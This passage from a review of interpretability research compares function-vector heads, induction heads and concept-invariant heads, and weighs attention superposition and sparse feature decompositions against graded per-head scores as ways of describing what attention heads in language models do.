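This correlation can mislead an ablation study. Removing induction heads at first seemed to damage in-context learning more than removing random heads. But when Yin and Steinhardt spared the top 2% of FV heads, removing induction heads did no more damage than random removal in models with over a billion parameters. Removing FV heads while sparing the top induction heads still caused a large drop in accuracy. The result also depends on how one defines in-context learning. Some earlier researchers measured it by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, and on that measure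 induction heads mattered more than FV heads in models with over 345 million parameters.

In seven Pythia models, many heads that ended as FV heads had high induction scores early in training. These scores later fell as their FV scores rose, and no head made the opposite change. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction may be a step towards learning the more complex FV mechanism. The heads may instead be polysemantic, with lower average induction scores because they still do induction in only some contexts. Yin and Steinhardt consider this explanation harder to reconcile with the damage from removing FV heads that have low induction scores. But different FV heads may have different histories, and classifying each head's attention row by row would test the polysemantic explanation more directly.

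### Heads that cause an answer and heads that represent a concept

In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) compared the FV score with a test of whether a head represents a concept in the same way across formats. They used seven concepts, such as antonyms and plurals, in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple choice in English. For each head, they measured how similar its outputs were for every pair of prompts in a set of 1,050. A head scored highly if its outputs were similar for prompts with the same concept, whatever their format.

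The table shows how many heads appear near the top of both rankings. The last column gives the number expected in both top 100s if the rankings were unrelated, which is 100² divided by the number of heads.

| Model | Heads | Shared in top 5 | Top 20 | Top 50 | Top 100 | Expected in top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 0 | 1 | 12 | 28 | 9.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5,120 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 2.0 |
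| Qwen2.5 7B | 784 | 0 | 4 | 15 | 39 | 12.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 5,120 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 13 | 2.0 |

Opiełka and colleagues conclude that the two groups are largely distinct, which is true of the strongest heads. Further down, the rankings share about three to seven times as many heads as expected by chance, so the two properties are related. The test for concepts also identifies heads that represent all seven concepts at once, so it may miss a head that represents only antonyms.

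Opiełka and colleagues added each group's outputs to a prompt that mixed antonyms with translation into French. Both groups could promote antonyms, but the FV heads' effect depended on the format of the questions their outputs came from. For the word "salty", the invariant heads' outputs raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 to 54 percentage points in Llama 3.1 70B, whichever format they came from. The FV heads' outputs raised it by 56 points when they came from open English questions, but they promoted French tokens when they came from French questions and an opening bracket when they came from multiple-choice questions. The invariant heads had little effect when the prompt contained no examples of the concept.

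### Attention superposition

Conversely, one function may need several heads. Anthropic's interpretability team calls this attention superposition, by analogy with superposition in neurons, where a network can represent more features than it has neurons if each feature is a pattern across many of them.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describe a toy version. The team created five "true" attention features, each with its own attention pattern A_f and OV matrix V_f, and trained a model to reproduce their combined output with only two heads. Each head uses a weighted mixture of the five patterns and the same mixture of the five matrices. If m_f holds feature f's weights on the two heads and X holds the residual stream, the attention output is

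Σ_f Σ_g (m_f · m_g) A_f X V_g

The terms where f and g are the same feature are intended. The others are interference, in which one feature's attention pattern moves another feature's information. The interference would vanish if the five vectors m_f were all perpendicular to each other, but at most two nonzero vectors in a plane can be. If the vectors pointed to the corners of a regular pentagon, the interference would be 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for the other pairs, compared with 1 for the intended terms. The arrangement can still work if most features are inactive at any moment and each OV matrix has few nonzero entries. When the team made the OV matrices dense, superposition mostly disappeared.

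An earlier Anthropic toy model used phrases with gaps in which several continuations depend on the same earlier word. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* (2023) explains that one head's OV circuit receives only that earlier word as input, so it cannot distinguish the continuations. The team later found that a simpler two-head version had learned a conditional rule. A task that one head cannot do alone may therefore lead to cooperation between heads without being a good model of superposition in general.

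The evidence from real language models is suggestive. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic replaced an attention layer in an 18-layer model with 100,000 learned features, each of which moved information using its own weighted combination of the layer's attention patterns. When they restricted every feature to one head, the replacement usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same error, and the features more often linked unrelated tokens. They describe this as a "moderate update" towards attention superposition and ask readers to treat the results as preliminary. Features that can combine patterns are also more flexible, so they would probably do somewhat better even if each of the model's own features used a single head.

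In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained thousands of small attention units to replace each attention layer. Each unit writes in a single direction. About 25% of the units were spread over several of the original heads. In Pythia 160M, one unit that predicts "you" by induction was divided almost equally between heads 5.0 and 5.7. He and colleagues also cite Krzyzanowski's survey of GPT-2 small as having failed to interpret more than 90% of heads, but Krzyzanowski claimed that more than 90% of the heads appeared to do at least two tasks.

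The "you" unit may show only that heads 5.0 and 5.7 do similar work, since both are induction heads. For a confirmed case, Luger and colleagues want a behaviour that is hard to interpret from any single head but clear from several together. They know of no confirmed example in a real language model.

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) reports what it calls preliminary evidence that the second-layer heads in a small model divide the work among themselves. On average, the heads had the same attention pattern, each giving the right token about 0.8 of its attention, but their patterns differed on individual sequences. Their effects were also not additive, which suggests a division of work, although non-additive effects can arise in other ways, as the earlier ablation examples showed.

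### The case for features

If heads can have several functions and share them with other heads, researchers could label smaller units instead. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* makes the most direct case for this. It splits the weights of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters into the components mentioned earlier, which add up to the original weights. Training favours components of which few are needed on any given input, and tests this by removing the others in the combinations that do the most damage. Even behaviour as simple as attending to the previous token involved components that span several heads. The researchers also used their understanding of the components to edit the model's predictions of emotions by hand.

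Units smaller than a head can be described much more exactly than a label such as "arithmetic head" allows. He et al. found three units in Llama-3.1-8B that carry the first number in "36+62=". One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to a last digit of 4, 5 or 6, and the third to a last digit of 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three conditions.

Features can also explain attention that makes no sense at the level of tokens. Luger and colleagues found a head that attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a". An earlier head had written information about Zambia at the position of the "a", and the head they found responds when a place does not fit with others in the text. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" cut the attention from 0.87 to 0.08.

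Cho and colleagues raise a different objection to labels, which is that a growing list of head names does not show how heads are related. They use the directions in each head's weights to place heads in a continuous space instead of assigning them to classes. For this space to replace labels, heads that are close together in it should have similar effects when researchers remove or exchange them.

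### The case for heads with graded scores

Heads have the practical advantage of being part of the model. Anyone studying GPT-2 small has the same 144 heads and can remove one exactly. Most feature methods instead rely on an approximation of the attention layer, and what is true of the approximation may not be true of the model. The weight components avoid much of this problem, but so far the evidence for them comes from a small model.

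Features can also split one job into too many pieces. In He and colleagues' replacement, separate units do induction for "ve", last names, abbreviations and Italian text. Luger and colleagues argue that this happens because each unit can write in only one direction, while being able to copy any token requires many. If a head applies the same rule in all these cases, "induction head" may describe it better. Luger and colleagues also suspect that some attention jobs are irreducibly complex and would be hard to describe even with the right unit.

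Graded scores avoid some of the problems of single labels while keeping the head as the unit of analysis. For head 1.4, a researcher could report the share of positions at which each behaviour occurs, the effect of removing it there, and the share of positions left unexplained. For an FV head, the researcher could report a high induction score instead of discarding it at a cut-off. The scores cover only behaviours that someone has thought to measure, and two high scores do not show whether a head has two functions or one broader function.

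The two approaches can also be combined. *Weights Read and Write Features* keeps the named heads of the IOI circuit and describes the components inside each one. In the duplicate-token head 3.0, for example, components that respond to "John" contribute most to the attention between the two mentions of the name, and removing them greatly weakens that attention. Luger and colleagues propose splitting a polysemantic head, such as the line-width head, by finding weights for three new heads that each have one of its behaviours and together reproduce its output. This would test whether the three behaviours are separate, and researchers could still score and remove the new heads like ordinary ones.
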